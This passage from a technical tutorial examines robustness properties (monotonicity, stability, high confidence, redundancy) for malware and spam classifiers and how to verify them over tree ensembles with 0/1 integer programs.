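F*(P) = the minimum of F(φ(P′)) over all P′ with P ≼ P′.

An allowed transformation never lowers the new score. If the attacker turns P into P′, every program reachable from P′ was already reachable from P, so the minimum for P′ cannot be lower than the minimum for P.

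For the unconstrained app detector, the lowest reachable score always includes all three harmless features. F* therefore starts at −3.4 and adds 2.0 and 1.0 for the two suspicious features. Its highest possible value is −0.4, so it flags nothing, which fairly describes how the original detector performs against a competent attacker. Adding 1.9 to every value of F* gives exactly the monotone detector in the table. The construction provides robustness, but the defender still has to choose a new threshold that catches malware at a tolerable false positive rate.

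Krishnaswamy and colleagues also show that every truthful classifier is equivalent to a collection of simpler classifiers, each of which uses a fixed subset of the features and rejects anyone who has not reported them all. An applicant gets the best of the results. For programs with yes-or-no features, a monotone detector is a list of rules of the form "flag the program if it contains all of these items", and it flags a program when at least one rule applies. A blocklist is the simplest case, with one item per rule. Unlike the post-processing step g, a list of rules can be trained directly, although 20 features already give over a million subsets to choose from.

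### Features that fall when content grows

Features that record whether something is present usually don't decrease when content is added. Chen and colleagues' PDF features record whether particular paths occur in a file's object tree. Inserting anything under the pages branch changes at most 1,195 of these features, always from 0 to 1.

Proportions and averages can fall when content is added. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes a histogram that gives the proportion of each byte in a program's readable strings. Suppose these strings contain 2,000 characters, of which 100, or 5%, are the letter k. If an attacker adds 2,000 characters without a k, the proportion falls to 2.5%, even though nothing was removed. The proportions sum to one, so when one rises, another must fall. Since the attacker chooses which characters to add, requiring the score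 only to rise or only to fall with an entry of the histogram doesn't guarantee that added content can't lower the score. Gimenez and colleagues advise against such features for this reason.

The share of tweets with links has the same flaw. The toy classifier for Twitter accounts is monotone in both of its features, because its score never falls as the link share rises and never rises as followers increase. But the spammer still evaded it by posting 350 harmless tweets, which lowered the link share. Monotonicity in the link share only prevents spammers from lowering their score by raising that share, which they have little reason to try.

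Chen and colleagues (2021) specify this direction for the link share and list the feature as low-cost, so they clearly expect spammers to change it. The direction reflects a judgement that accounts with more links are more suspicious, but it does not imply that an attacker can only increase the feature. Posting tweets also changes the total and daily numbers of tweets, to which they assign no direction.

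The obvious fix is to replace the share with a count. The spammer has 90 tweets with links both before and after the dilution, so the dilution would not lower the score from a monotone classifier that uses this count. But an honest user who has posted 4,500 tweets over several years may also have 90 with links. If the two accounts are alike in other respects, a detector that flags the spammer must flag the honest user too.

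Better features would not avoid this. The spammer could post 4,400 harmless tweets instead of 350 and end up with the same totals as the honest user. If M includes posting harmless tweets without limit, and nothing else separates the two accounts, every robust detector that flags the spammer must also flag the honest user. The defender can accept the false alarms, find a feature that the spammer cannot imitate, or settle for a weaker guarantee that limits how much the score can fall.

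### Removing and replacing content

A monotone score may fall when an attacker removes content. Often it should, since a file without its exploit is harmless, but some removals leave the malware working. For example, the PDF object that holds the exploit normally states the length of its data. Chen and colleagues note that many PDF readers can decode the data without a correct length, so malware authors can delete that entry to avoid detection. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible for Android malware too, but exclude them from their guarantee.

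In principle, a defender can add removals to the list M, and the theorem still applies. But if an attacker can both insert and delete an item, the change is reversible, so no feature can depend on that item. Only the parts that the malware needs to function can then count as evidence. In the PDF work, Chen and colleagues chose a separate, more limited guarantee for deletions. It covers any deletions within one main branch of the file's object tree, or two in a stronger version.

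Substitution combines a removal with an addition, so it can lower a monotone detector's score. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, the attacker replaces calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. Suppose a monotone detector adds 1.2 for every call to CreateFile and 0.2 for every call to CreateFileEx. Each replacement then lowers the score by 1.0. The detector can avoid this by using the total number of calls to either function, which the replacement does not change.

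### Learning which features to combine

An expert could find many such combinations by hand, but Gimenez and colleagues wanted to learn them from examples of attacks. Their method, ERDALT ("Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation"), places a linear layer in front of a monotone neural network. The linear layer computes weighted sums of the original features.

For each example, the method records how the attack changed the features. Replacing one CreateFile call changes the two counts by −1 and +1, so the perturbation vector is (−1, +1). If the linear layer passes on only the first count, its output for this vector is −1, which training penalises. If the layer adds the two counts with equal weight, the output is 0 and there is no penalty. Training also minimises the ordinary classification error and favours keeping features unmixed where possible.

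The method comes with a proof under one large assumption. The transformations in M must produce only a finite set of perturbation vectors, and all of them must be known during training. Suppose that the linear layer L gives a non-negative output for every vector in the set. An attack that uses many transformations changes the features by a sum δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ of such vectors. Because L is linear,

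L(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) = L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δₙ) ≥ 0.

The inputs to the monotone network therefore never fall, and neither does the score.

Function calls fit the assumption well because one replacement changes the counts by the same amounts in every program. Shares don't fit it, because the effect of adding a tweet depends on the tweets an account already has. One harmless tweet without a link lowers the link share by about 0.08 for an account with 9 links in 10 tweets, but by only about 0.009 for an account with 90 in 100. No finite list can contain all the resulting vectors.

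Gimenez and colleagues trained ERDALT on the EMBER features of 12,000 malicious programs, 12,000 harmless programs and 1,033 adversarial examples. They repeated the test with eight attacks on 200 detected samples. The table shows the results with and without each component. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

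| Neural network | AUC | Samples that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Monotonicity alone made the network less accurate and easier to evade. This is consistent with the theorem, whose first condition does not hold here because an attacker can lower many EMBER features by adding content. Once the linear layer had removed or combined the fragile features, monotonicity raised the share of samples that resisted evasion from 91% to 96%.

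Attacks still succeeded on the remaining 4%, or eight samples, so the conditions of the proof did not fully hold. Either the attacks produced changes outside the known set or training had not fully removed the negative outputs. Gimenez and colleagues call the method empirical rather than certified because it learns what attackers can do from a limited collection of examples.

A cruder method did better in the same test. Gimenez and colleagues discarded every feature whose value had decreased in any adversarial example and trained a random forest on the rest. It reached an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack succeeded. The random forest is not monotone, so the theorem does not apply to it. Monotone boosted trees trained on the same features also resisted every attack, but their AUC was only 86.7%. Their guarantee covers only transformations that never lower the selected features.

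ERDALT's main attraction is that it can use byte and string features that the cruder method discards. Its guarantee is weakest for these same features, because the effect of added text on a byte histogram depends on the text already there.

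## Stability, high confidence and redundancy: limits on what cheap changes can do

Monotonicity gives little protection for a feature that an attacker can move in either direction, such as the share of tweets with links. Chen and colleagues (2021) propose weaker properties for such features. These allow a cheap change to lower the score, but they either limit the drop or prevent the change from undoing a high-confidence detection. Unlike monotonicity, these properties all depend on the size of the scores, so shrinking a classifier's scores enough can satisfy all of them without making it any harder to evade.

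### Stability

Stability in feature j with constant c means that |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c for all x and x′ that differ only in that feature, by any amount. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, the score of an account with 2,000 followers changes by 1.31 when its link share drops from 0.9 to 0.223, so the classifier is not stable in link share with constant 1.

For a set J of features, the definition becomes

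for all x and x′: if all features outside J are equal, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c‖x − x′‖₀,

where ‖x − x′‖₀ is the number of features in which the two inputs differ. The constant c is thus a Lipschitz constant for a distance that counts changed features. Tree ensembles can have one even though their scores jump, because by this measure two different inputs are always at least 1 apart.

The version for sets follows from stability in each feature of J separately. If a spammer changes three features, we can consider the changes one at a time. Each moves the score by at most c, so together they move it by at most 3c. For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues set the constant at 8 for each of the eight low-cost features, so changing one moves the score by at most 8 and changing all eight moves it by at most 64.

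### Small neighbourhood

The small neighbourhood property covers slight changes to all features at once, including the costly ones:

for all x and x′: if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ cε.

Here d(x, x′) is the largest value of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|/σᵢ over all features i, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. Dividing by σᵢ puts features with different ranges on a common scale. Suppose the standard deviation is 5,000 for follower counts and 0.3 for link shares. With ε = 0.1, the property would cover changes of up to 500 followers and 0.03 in link share.

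The property limits the effect of a change to cε for one fixed ε, and the guaranteed limit is still cε for smaller changes. This makes it weaker than a Lipschitz bound, which has a similar form but would halve the limit when the change is halved. A tree ensemble could not offer much more, since a tiny change can push an input across a cut-off and make the output jump.

Chen and colleagues chose these values for their three tasks:

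| Task | Stable features | Stability constant | ε | c for small neighbourhood | Limit cε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptojacking pages | all 7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Spam accounts | 8 low-cost | 8 | 0.1 | 50 | 5 |
| Spam links | 4 low-cost | 8 | 1.5 | 10 | 15 |

(Their text gives the cryptojacking limit as 0.01, but 0.2 × 0.5 is 0.1.)

The cryptojacking classifier trained only for stability also had the small neighbourhood property, and the one trained only for small neighbourhood was also stable. In general, though, neither property implies the other. A classifier that adds 0.1 to the score for each of seven features above its cut-off is stable with constant 0.1, but an input just below all seven cut-offs can cross them all with tiny changes, which raises the score by 0.7. Conversely, a classifier's score might depend on one feature and rise by 0.1 at each of twenty cut-offs spaced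 half a standard deviation apart. Changing that feature by 0.2 standard deviations crosses at most one cut-off, but a large change can move the score by 2.

### High confidence

The high confidence property is about decisions. For a set J of low-cost features and a confidence threshold δ, it requires that

for all x and x′: if all features outside J are equal and g(F(x)) ≥ δ, then F(x′) ≥ 0.

Features that are cheap to change may still decide the result when the classifier is unsure, so they can improve its accuracy on spammers who do not fake them. But changing only these features cannot make the classifier stop flagging an input that it flagged with confidence δ or more.

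When g is the sigmoid function, a confidence of at least δ is the same as a score of at least g⁻¹(δ) = ln(δ/(1 − δ)). Chen and colleagues use δ = 0.98 throughout, which corresponds to a score of ln 49, or about 3.89.

δ determines how much the cheap features can influence the classifier's decisions. At δ = 0.5, the property would cover every flagged input. Two inputs with the same costly features would then always get the same label, so the cheap features could never affect a decision. As δ rises, the property protects fewer detections and the classifier can make more use of the cheap features.

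The toy classifier for Twitter accounts satisfies the property for δ = 0.9 if the link share is the only low-cost feature. This δ corresponds to a score of 2.20, and the only accounts above it have fewer than 200 followers and a score of 2.3. Changing the link share of such an account cannot lower its score below 0.3. This protection depends on the other features staying fixed. If a spammer with links in 90% of tweets goes from 150 followers to 200, the score falls from 2.3 to 2.0, and the property no longer applies. Cutting the link share to 20% then lowers the score to −0.9.

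### Limiting the largest drop

A stronger property, which Chen and colleagues call maximum score decrease, limits the drop for every input, whatever its confidence:

for all x and x′: if all features outside J are equal, then F(x) − F(x′) ≤ g⁻¹(δ).

It implies the high confidence property for the same J and δ:

1. Take an input x with g(F(x)) ≥ δ. Because g is increasing, F(x) ≥ g⁻¹(δ).
2. Let x′ be any input that differs from x only in features in J. By assumption, F(x′) ≥ F(x) − g⁻¹(δ).
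3. Combining the two gives F(x′) ≥ g⁻¹(δ) − g⁻¹(δ) = 0, so the classifier still labels x′ malicious.

The converse is false. At δ = 0.9 the toy classifier has the high confidence property, but changing the link share lowers some scores by 2.9, which is more than 2.20. These large drops start from scores of 2.0 or less, which the high confidence property does not cover.

Despite its name, maximum score decrease also limits increases. The definition covers all pairs that agree outside J, so if it covers (x, x′) it also covers (x′, x), and the score can rise by no more than it can fall. The property is therefore a form of stability with constant g⁻¹(δ), in which the limit stays the same however many features in J change. This probably explains why the account and link classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained for high confidence also satisfied stability with constant 8. Their training method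 aims for a maximum drop of 3.89 for one cheap feature, and a classifier that achieves this is stable with constant 3.89.

The symmetry disappears in the local version, where x is a given test input and only x′ varies. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, reports checks of local versions of stability, maximum score decrease and small neighbourhood on Twitter accounts and links, using the constants of Chen and colleagues. They trained a separate boosted tree model for each property and task, and every test input passed. This does not show that the models resist all evasion, since an account whose score falls from 1 to −2 satisfies a maximum decrease of 3.89. The result also covers only the test inputs, and Calzavara and colleagues leave the global versions to future work.

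### Changing several cheap features

Redundancy concerns attackers who change more than one cheap feature. The defender sorts low-cost features into groups J₁, …, Jₘ and requires that

for all x and x′: if all features outside the groups are equal, g(F(x)) ≥ δ, and at least one group is unchanged, then F(x′) ≥ 0.

To undo a confident detection, an attacker must therefore change at least one feature in every group.

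For spam accounts, Chen and colleagues form four groups of two features each:

- the lengths of the user name (from five characters up) and of the profile description
- the total and daily numbers of tweets
- the shares of tweets with links and with unique links
- the shares of tweets with mentions and with unique mentions of other users

The classifier must satisfy redundancy between any two groups, so m is 2. Only the two groups in a pair may change, and one of them must stay the same, so all the changes fall within a single group. The six possible pairs therefore give only four requirements, one for each group: changing both of its features never undoes a confident detection. Redundancy across all four groups at once would be much stronger, because a spammer could then change any three groups, or six features, without escaping.

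How redundancy relates to high confidence depends on which features may change together. The definition of high confidence lets the attacker change everything in J. In their experiments on accounts and links, however, Chen and colleagues require only that the detection survive a change to any one low-cost feature. For confident detections of spam accounts, this gives four possible guarantees, from strongest to weakest:

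1. The detection survives changes to all eight low-cost features (high confidence as defined).
2. It survives changes to any three groups (redundancy across all four groups).
3. It survives changes to any one group (redundancy between pairs, as in the experiments).
4. It survives a change to any one feature (high confidence, as in the experiments).

Each guarantee implies the next because it covers every change the next one covers, so redundancy implies high confidence for these classifiers. The argument works only if both properties use the same δ and every low-cost feature belongs to a group. Redundancy does not protect against changes to a low-cost feature that the defender left out of the groups.

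A single action by a spammer can easily go beyond what the two weakest guarantees cover. Posting 350 harmless tweets changes the total number of tweets, the number per day and the share with links, so it affects at least two groups of features. The properties in the experiments do not rule out the possibility that this reverses a confident detection.

### What a stability constant of 8 allows

A detection with confidence 0.98 has a score of 3.89. If the stability constant is 8, changing one cheap feature could lower that score to −4.11, which the classifier labels benign. Only detections with a score of at least 8 (a confidence of about 0.9997) are certain to survive one such change. An account is certain to stay detected after changes to all eight cheap features only if its score is at least 64.

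Chen and colleagues also trained account classifiers with stability constants of 4 and 2. The table shows how far the score of a 0.98-confidence detection could fall in each case.

| Stability constant | After one cheap change | After two cheap changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4.11 | −12.11 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −4.11 |
| 2 | 1.89 | −0.11 |

Only the constant of 2 is small enough to imply high confidence, and only for one change at a time. For the guarantee to cover all eight cheap features together, the constant would have to be 3.89/8, or about 0.49.

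These are the lowest scores that stability permits, so the real drops may be smaller. But in practice, the account and link classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained for stability alone, with a constant of 8, both violated the high confidence property.

A constant of 8 is too large even for the weaker, confidence-based robustness proposed by Athavale and colleagues, which allows a change to flip the label as long as the classifier is unsure of the new one. Going from 98% confidence in "malicious" to 98% confidence in "benign" takes a drop of 2 × 3.89 = 7.78 in the score. A drop of 8 would take the score from 3.89 to −4.11, where the classifier is more than 98% confident that the input is benign.

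Athavale and colleagues prove that the stricter property always implies the weaker one at the same or any higher confidence threshold. Their counterexample to the converse is a classifier whose score is the value of its only feature. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the confident inputs are those above 1.10 or below −1.10. A change of at most 1.5 cannot move an input from one confident region to the other, so the weaker property holds, but it can move an input from 1.1 to −0.4, which changes the label and breaks the stricter property.

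A spam account detected with confidence 0.98 has a score of 3.89, which is less than the small neighbourhood limit for spam accounts. Changing each feature by a tenth of a standard deviation could therefore lower the score to −1.11. For spam links, the limit of 15 protects only detections with a score of at least 15.

### Dividing every score by a constant

The natural response is to ask for smaller constants, but a defender can get these without making the classifier any harder to evade. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this consequence, but it follows directly from their definitions. Take any classifier F whose scores have an upper limit, which includes every tree ensemble, and divide its scores by a large number K:

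G(x) = F(x)/K.

G(x) is at least zero exactly when F(x) is, so the two classifiers make the same decision on every input, and the same attacks evade both. But if F satisfies stability with constant c, G satisfies it with constant c/K, and the limits for small neighbourhood and maximum score decrease shrink in the same way. With a large enough K, G meets any positive limit the defender chooses.

High confidence and redundancy become easy to satisfy for a different reason. If the highest score of F is S, the highest score of G is S/K, so once K is greater than S/3.89, no input reaches a confidence of 0.98. Both properties then hold vacuously, because there are no confident detections for an attacker to undo.

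Here is an invented example in which the scores of the original classifier range from −20 to 20.

| | Original scores | Scores divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | almost 1 | 0.88 |
| Largest effect of one cheap change | 12 | 1.2 |
| Stability with constant 8 | violated | satisfied |
| High confidence with δ = 0.98 | violated | satisfied vacuously |
| A spammer's score before the cheap change | 5 | 0.5 |
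| The same spammer's score afterwards | −7 | −0.7 |

The spammer evades both classifiers with the same change. The toy classifier has the same weakness without any division. Its highest score is 2.3, which is too low to reach the confidence threshold δ = 0.98, so it satisfies the high confidence property even though a spammer can lower their score from 2.0 to −0.9 by posting harmless tweets.

Monotonicity does not have this problem. F(x) ≤ F(x′) holds exactly when G(x) ≤ G(x′), so dividing the scores preserves their order and does not change whether the classifier is monotonic. The other properties are affected because they compare a score, or the difference between two scores, with a fixed number.

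Ordinary performance measures would not reveal the problem either. Chen and colleagues report five for each classifier: the true and false positive rates, accuracy, AUC and the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. All five depend only on the classifier's decisions or the order of its scores, so they are identical for F and G.

These guarantees are therefore useful only if we also know how large the classifier's scores are. One could show that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.98 are malicious. Dividing the scores of a calibrated classifier would spoil its calibration. A simpler option is to report the share of malicious test inputs that receive a confidence of at least δ. The high confidence property is useful if 90% of spam accounts score above 0.98, but nearly useless if only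 1% do. Chen and colleagues do not report this share for any of their classifiers.

The account and link classifiers trained only for stability still had confident detections somewhere in feature space, because they violated the high confidence property, and a violation requires at least one input with a confidence of 0.98. The link classifier trained for high confidence violated the small neighbourhood limit of 15, so it must have two inputs whose scores are more than 15 apart. Its scores had therefore not shrunk to almost nothing, although the large ones might all be negative. The account classifier trained for all five properties satisfies every limit, so its results allow no such inference.

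### The cryptojacking classifier has no confident detections

For cryptojacking pages, Chen and colleagues require all seven features to be stable with constant 0.1, as the table above shows. Changing at most seven features can turn any page's feature vector into any other, so no two scores are more than 0.7 apart. If the classifier labels at least one input benign, that input scores below zero, and all others must score below 0.7. The highest possible confidence is therefore about 0.67.

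No input comes close to 0.98, so the high confidence property holds vacuously. This is true of every cryptojacking classifier that satisfies the stability requirement, including the one Chen and colleagues trained for all four of the task's properties at once. Their verifier correctly reported that this classifier satisfies high confidence, but the result adds no protection. The classifier still caught every malicious page in the test set, because it flags any page that scores zero or more.

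The stability guarantee for the same classifier is more useful. Renaming a hash function, the only cheap change, can move the score by at most 0.1, so any page that scores at least 0.1 is still detected after the change. The highest possible score is 0.7, and the published error rates do not show how many malicious pages score at least 0.1, so the guarantee could cover most of them or only some.

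Another cryptojacking classifier satisfied the high confidence property for a better reason. Chen and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees for comparison and found that none of the trees used the hash function feature, so renaming the function does not change the score. This protection is real, even though nobody trained the classifier to have the property.

### Does training keep the scores large?

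Nobody deliberately divides a classifier's scores by a large number, and ordinary training discourages small scores. Chen and colleagues train with log-loss (binary cross-entropy). A malicious example with score s adds ln(1 + e⁻ˢ) to the loss, and a benign one adds ln(1 + eˢ). A malicious example that scores 5 adds 0.007. If its score shrinks to 0.5, the decision is the same but the loss rises to 0.474, about 70 times as much. Minimising this loss pushes the scores of malicious and benign examples apart, even after both are on the correct side of zero.

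This is a good reply to the claim that training would shrink the scores for no reason, but it is less convincing when training must also satisfy a property. Training then minimizes loss only among classifiers that satisfy the property, and small scores are one way to satisfy it. Under the cryptojacking requirement, they are the only way. Log-loss still pushes the scores apart, but only as far as the stability limit allows. With half the examples malicious and all scores within a range of 0.7, the best possible result is 0.35 for every malicious page and −0.35 for every benign one. The average loss is then 0.53, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that scores every page zero.

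The outlook is better for the two Twitter tasks because stability there applies only to the low-cost features. Seven account features and 21 link features can still produce large scores, and minimizing log-loss favors using them. These classifiers therefore probably make a good number of confident detections, particularly for links, where the costly features alone caught about 80% of malicious links. But a link can be detected with a score just above zero, so this figure does not measure the share above δ.

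Training with log-loss also does not give every malicious input a high score. If malicious and benign accounts with certain features are equally common, the score that minimizes log-loss for those features is zero. Spammers who closely resemble ordinary users should therefore get low scores even from an ideal classifier, and the high confidence property will not protect those detections.

The meaning of 0.98 also varies with the training data. For the account classifiers, Chen and colleagues gave malicious examples a weight of 0.2 to keep false positives down, so the ideal classifier outputs one fifth of the true odds that an account is malicious. An output confidence of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) therefore corresponds to a true probability of 99.6% (odds of 245 to 1). Fewer spam accounts will reach this level than would reach a true probability of 98%.

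Attacks are rarer in deployment than in most training sets, so the same score corresponds to a lower probability of an attack. If a classifier is calibrated on balanced data and one link in a thousand is malicious in use, odds of 49 to 1 that a link is malicious become 49 to 999, or a 4.7% chance. The property still protects the same inputs, since it concerns scores, but those are no longer necessarily the inputs a human analyst would be sure about.

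### Measures that do not depend on scale

If a detected input scores s and each cheap feature can lower the score by at most c, the stability constant, an attacker must change more than s/c cheap features to undo the detection. For s = 5 and c = 2, that means at least three features. The ratio s/c is more informative than the score alone because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Dividing all scores by ten gives s = 0.5 and c = 0.2, and the attacker must still change at least three features. A defender could therefore report how many malicious test inputs need at least one, two or three cheap changes to evade detection.

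Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, use a similar ratio for classifiers with smooth scores. They divide the gap between the scores of two classes by a limit on how quickly that gap can change near the input, which gives a minimum size for any change that flips the label. They argue that an ideal classifier is nearly flat over large regions with sharp transitions between them, so a constant for the whole input space would reflect only the transitions and give a poor bound. For a similar reason, the toy classifier's constant of 2.9 for the link share is too loose for some accounts.

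The high confidence property avoids this problem because it allows large drops that start from low scores. But the defender still has to choose δ. In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) search for the smallest threshold that works, which is the lowest confidence above which a given kind of change never alters the label. They define confidence as the gap between the score of the chosen class and the highest score of any other. In one test, the change blacked out a small square at the centre of an image of a handwritten digit. Within three hours, the method found the exact confidence above which this change never turns a "2" into a "3".

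That threshold also shrinks with the scores, so it does not show by itself how robust the classifier is. Dividing all scores by ten divides the threshold by ten and leaves the same inputs above it. A more informative measure is the number of malicious test inputs above the threshold. For the toy classifier and changes to the link share, any threshold above 2.0 works, so the protected accounts are those that score 2.3. The measure would then be the share of real spam accounts that reach that score.

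*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space of a tree ensemble into regions and counts those in which a small change to chosen features can lead to misclassification. The method uses no test data, and the count shows how widespread such regions are, which a single counterexample cannot. But a region counts the same whether it contains half of all spam accounts or none, so most spammers could still evade the classifier easily when the count is low.

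A share of malicious test inputs reflects which accounts spammers use, but only in the data the defender has collected. The share can fall if spammers move from accounts that score 5 to accounts that score 3.

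## Checking a property over every input

Testing can refute any of these properties by finding a single counterexample, but it cannot prove that a property holds, since a feature such as the share of tweets with links has infinitely many possible values. A complete check is possible for classifiers made of trees or similar rules, because they only compare each feature with a limited number of cut-offs. Chen and colleagues (2021) use this to turn the search for a counterexample into a finite problem whose variables are each 0 or 1. A standard solver then either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none.

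### Dividing the inputs into boxes

The toy classifier for Twitter accounts compares the link share with 0.3 and 0.6, and the number of followers with 200 and 1,500. These cut-offs divide each feature into three ranges, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, or boxes. All accounts in a box have the same score, so nine accounts, one from each box, can represent every possible account.

If feature j has mⱼ cut-offs, the number of boxes is (m₁ + 1)(m₂ + 1)…(mₙ + 1). The ordinary cryptojacking baseline of Chen and colleagues has four trees of depth at most four, so each tree has at most 15 tests and the model has at most 60 cut-offs across its seven features. That gives at most 7.29 million boxes, which a laptop could score in seconds.

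Their baseline for spam accounts is only slightly bigger, with ten trees of depth five and 15 features, but it can have up to 310 cut-offs and so up to about 10²⁰ boxes. Scoring them all at a billion boxes per second would take more than 3,000 years, and a property that compares two inputs has even more combinations to check. A verifier for such a model therefore has to rule out many boxes at once.

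### Atoms, clauses and logic ensembles

Chen and colleagues write their classifiers as lists of rules. The smallest part of a rule is an atom, which is a test αxⱼ < β on one feature, where training sets the numbers α and β. A negative α reverses the test, so −xⱼ < −0.3 means xⱼ > 0.3. A clause joins several atoms and has an activation value R:

B₁ ∧ B₂ ∧ … ∧ Bₘ → R.

The sign ∧ means "and". The clause adds R to the score if all its atoms are true, and otherwise it adds nothing. A logic ensemble is a set of such clauses, and its score for an input is the total that its clauses add.

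Any tree can be written this way, with one clause per leaf that lists the tests on the path to it. The second tree of the toy classifier becomes:

- followers < 200 → +0.7
- followers ≥ 200 ∧ link share < 0.6 → −0.5
- followers ≥ 200 ∧ link share ≥ 0.6 → +0.4

Every account satisfies exactly one of these clauses. If training raises the cut-off in the first clause to 300 and leaves the other two clauses unchanged, an account with 250 followers and a link share of 0.2 satisfies the first two clauses and gets the sum of their values, 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The three clauses are then no longer the leaves of a tree, because an input can reach only one leaf of a tree. Training often has this effect. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, one round of training turned a tree for Twitter accounts into clauses that did not form a tree.

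Logic ensembles are more expressive than trees only for a given number of clauses. A clause with m atoms is equivalent to a tree with m tests that returns R at one leaf and zero at the others. A verifier for tree ensembles can therefore also check logic ensembles, although it may have to handle many more trees.

### A small cryptojacking classifier

Chen and colleagues illustrate their method with two features of a web page: whether it uses WebAssembly, which runs code in the browser at nearly full speed, and the number of web workers. The defender wants the score never to fall as the number of workers rises. The first clause of the classifier below comes from their example, and the other three are invented.

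| Clause | WebAssembly (1 if used, 0 if not) | Web workers | Activation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.5 | below 1.5 | −1.99 |
| 2 | 0.5 or more | below 2.5 | +1.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 or more | 2.5 or more | +1.1 |
| 4 | below 0.5 | 1.5 or more | +0.3 |

A 0/1 integer linear program consists of variables that must each be 0 or 1 and a list of linear equations and inequalities that they must satisfy. The following program describes a violation of monotonicity in the number of workers:

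1. There is one variable per atom, equal to 1 if the atom is true: p₁ for WebAssembly < 0.5, p₂ for workers < 1.5 and p₃ for workers < 2.5.
2. A page with fewer than 1.5 workers also has fewer than 2.5, so p₂ ≤ p₃.
3. There is one variable per clause, equal to 1 if all its conditions hold. Clause 2 needs p₁ = 0 and p₃ = 1, so its variable must satisfy l₂ ≤ 1 − p₁, l₂ ≤ p₃ and l₂ ≥ p₃ − p₁. The other clauses have similar constraints.
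4. The score is F(x) = −1.99l₁ + 1.8l₂ + 1.1l₃ + 0.3l₄.
5. A second copy of all the variables, written p′ and l′, describes the changed page x′ and obeys the same constraints.
6. The use of WebAssembly stays the same, so p₁ = p′₁.
7. The changed page has at least as many workers, so p′₂ ≤ p₂ and p′₃ ≤ p₃.
8. The property fails, so F(x) > F(x′).

One solution has p = (0, 1, 1) and p′ = (0, 0, 0). The first page satisfies only clause 2 and scores 1.8, and the second satisfies only clause 3 and scores 1.1. The verifier gets an actual counterexample by picking any values in these two boxes. One such pair, from Chen and colleagues, is a WebAssembly page with one worker and the same page with three.

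Now suppose training raises the value of clause 3 to 2.0. A page without WebAssembly scores −1.99 with up to one worker and 0.3 with more. A page with WebAssembly scores 1.8 with up to two workers and 2.0 with more. The score never falls as the number of workers increases, so no assignment satisfies all eight steps. The solver reports that the program is infeasible, which proves the property for every page, including one with 10,000 workers.

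### Getting the direction right

The inequality in step 7 is easy to reverse by mistake. Each atom variable is 1 when the feature is below a cut-off, so raising the feature can only change variables from 1 to 0. If xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and x′ⱼ is below a cut-off, xⱼ is below it too, so p′ ≤ p for every cut-off of feature j. Conversely, if p′ ≤ p for every cut-off of feature j, xⱼ is in the same range as x′ⱼ or a lower one, so we can choose values in these ranges with xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ. The constraints in step 7 therefore describe exactly the pairs in the definition of monotonicity.

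The constraint printed in Chen and colleagues' paper counts the true atoms instead, and they explain that the larger input must have at least one more true atom. With atoms of the form xⱼ < η, it should have fewer. A program built this way would search for violations in the wrong direction and reject the repaired classifier above. The error is probably in the paper and not in their software, because their verifier accepted all three monotone XGBoost models they trained, and a reversed check should have rejected them.

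### Encoding the other properties

Only the last three steps depend on the property. The table shows what replaces them.

| Property | What may change | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | one feature, in either direction | F(x) − F(x′) > c |
| High confidence, δ = 0.98 | the low-cost features | F(x) ≥ 3.89 and F(x′) < 0 |
| Redundancy, δ = 0.98 | the low-cost features in all groups but one | F(x) ≥ 3.89 and F(x′) < 0 |
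| Small neighbourhood | all features, each by at most ε standard deviations | F(x) − F(x′) > cε |

Stability limits both rises and falls in the classifier's output, but one inequality is enough because x and x′ are interchangeable. Extra constraints can limit the range over which a feature changes. For instance, user names are low-cost only if they have at least five characters, so the program must require both inputs to meet that minimum.

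The small neighbourhood property needs more atoms because the distance between the two inputs matters. Let r be the largest allowed change to a feature. For each cut-off η, the program needs extra atoms at η − r and η + r. If x is below η − r, then x′ must be below η, and if x′ is below η, then x must be below η + r. Chen and colleagues add the same two atoms but describe a looser condition in which both inputs lie between η − r and η + r. Two such values can be up to 2r apart, so this check may report violations that are not violations under the definition.

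Chen and colleagues solve these programs with Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. Such solvers avoid listing every box by first allowing the variables to take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier. If this easier problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver sets one variable to 0 and then to 1, and examines each case in the same way. If the easier problem has no solution in one of these cases, the solver can discard all the boxes in that case at once.

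### Checking one tree at a time

Monotonicity has a much faster test. If no tree's value falls when a feature rises, the sum of the trees' values cannot fall either. A tree of depth five has at most 32 leaves, so checking it requires comparing at most 1,024 pairs. XGBoost can guarantee the property during training by keeping the values on one side of each split at or above those on the other.

An ensemble can fail this test and still be monotone. In the original cryptojacking classifier, a WebAssembly page's score drops from 1.8 to 1.1 at the third worker. If a second tree adds 1.0 for pages with at least three workers, WebAssembly pages score 1.8 with up to two workers and 2.1 with more. Other pages score −1.99, 0.3 and 1.3 as the number of workers rises. The sum is therefore monotone, although the first tree is not. Requiring every tree to be monotone rules out some monotone classifiers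 that the integer program accepts.

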